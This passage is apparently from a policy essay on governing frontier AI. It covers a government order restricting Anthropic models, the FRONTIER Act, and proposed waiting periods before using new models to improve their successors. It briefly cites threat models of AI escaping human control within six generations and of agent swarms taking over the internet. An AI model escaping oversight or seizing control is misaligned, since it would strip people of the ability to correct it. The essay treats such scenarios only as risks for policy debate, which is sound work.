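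The government has also used much blunter powers. That same month, the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. A tripwire is supposed to tell companies in advance what will trigger a restriction, but this order imposed one without such notice. LawAI objected that officials were using powers never designed for such systems and denying the company due process, and it wanted Congress to legislate.

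Congress has at least begun work on federal oversight. On 23 July a bipartisan group of representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the release of a discussion draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

**Waiting periods.** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

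The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control. Waiting 14 days before each generation would gain 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would gain 360 to 540 days.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. On Häggström's assumptions, the proposed law would provide about 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's version would provide less than a quarter of the minimum. Both totals are probably too high, because companies could keep improving AI with older models during each wait.

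Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. These are good reasons to put an independent agency in charge of the waiting periods, which Amodei's proposed law would partly do. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

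In September 2026, Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The waiting periods don't depend on this forecast, since they would apply whenever a much more capable model appeared, but public support for them might. If September 2027 passes without such a swarm, many people will remember the forecast as a false alarm, even if AI is by then doing most of the research on its successors.

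Governments can prepare to slow AI development without deciding now whether to do it. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but much less certainty about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. IFP still favours some preparation, partly because a government caught by surprise may adopt a badly reasoned measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Training inspectors and agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities would cost little compared with a pause, and there may not be time to do either after an emergency begins.
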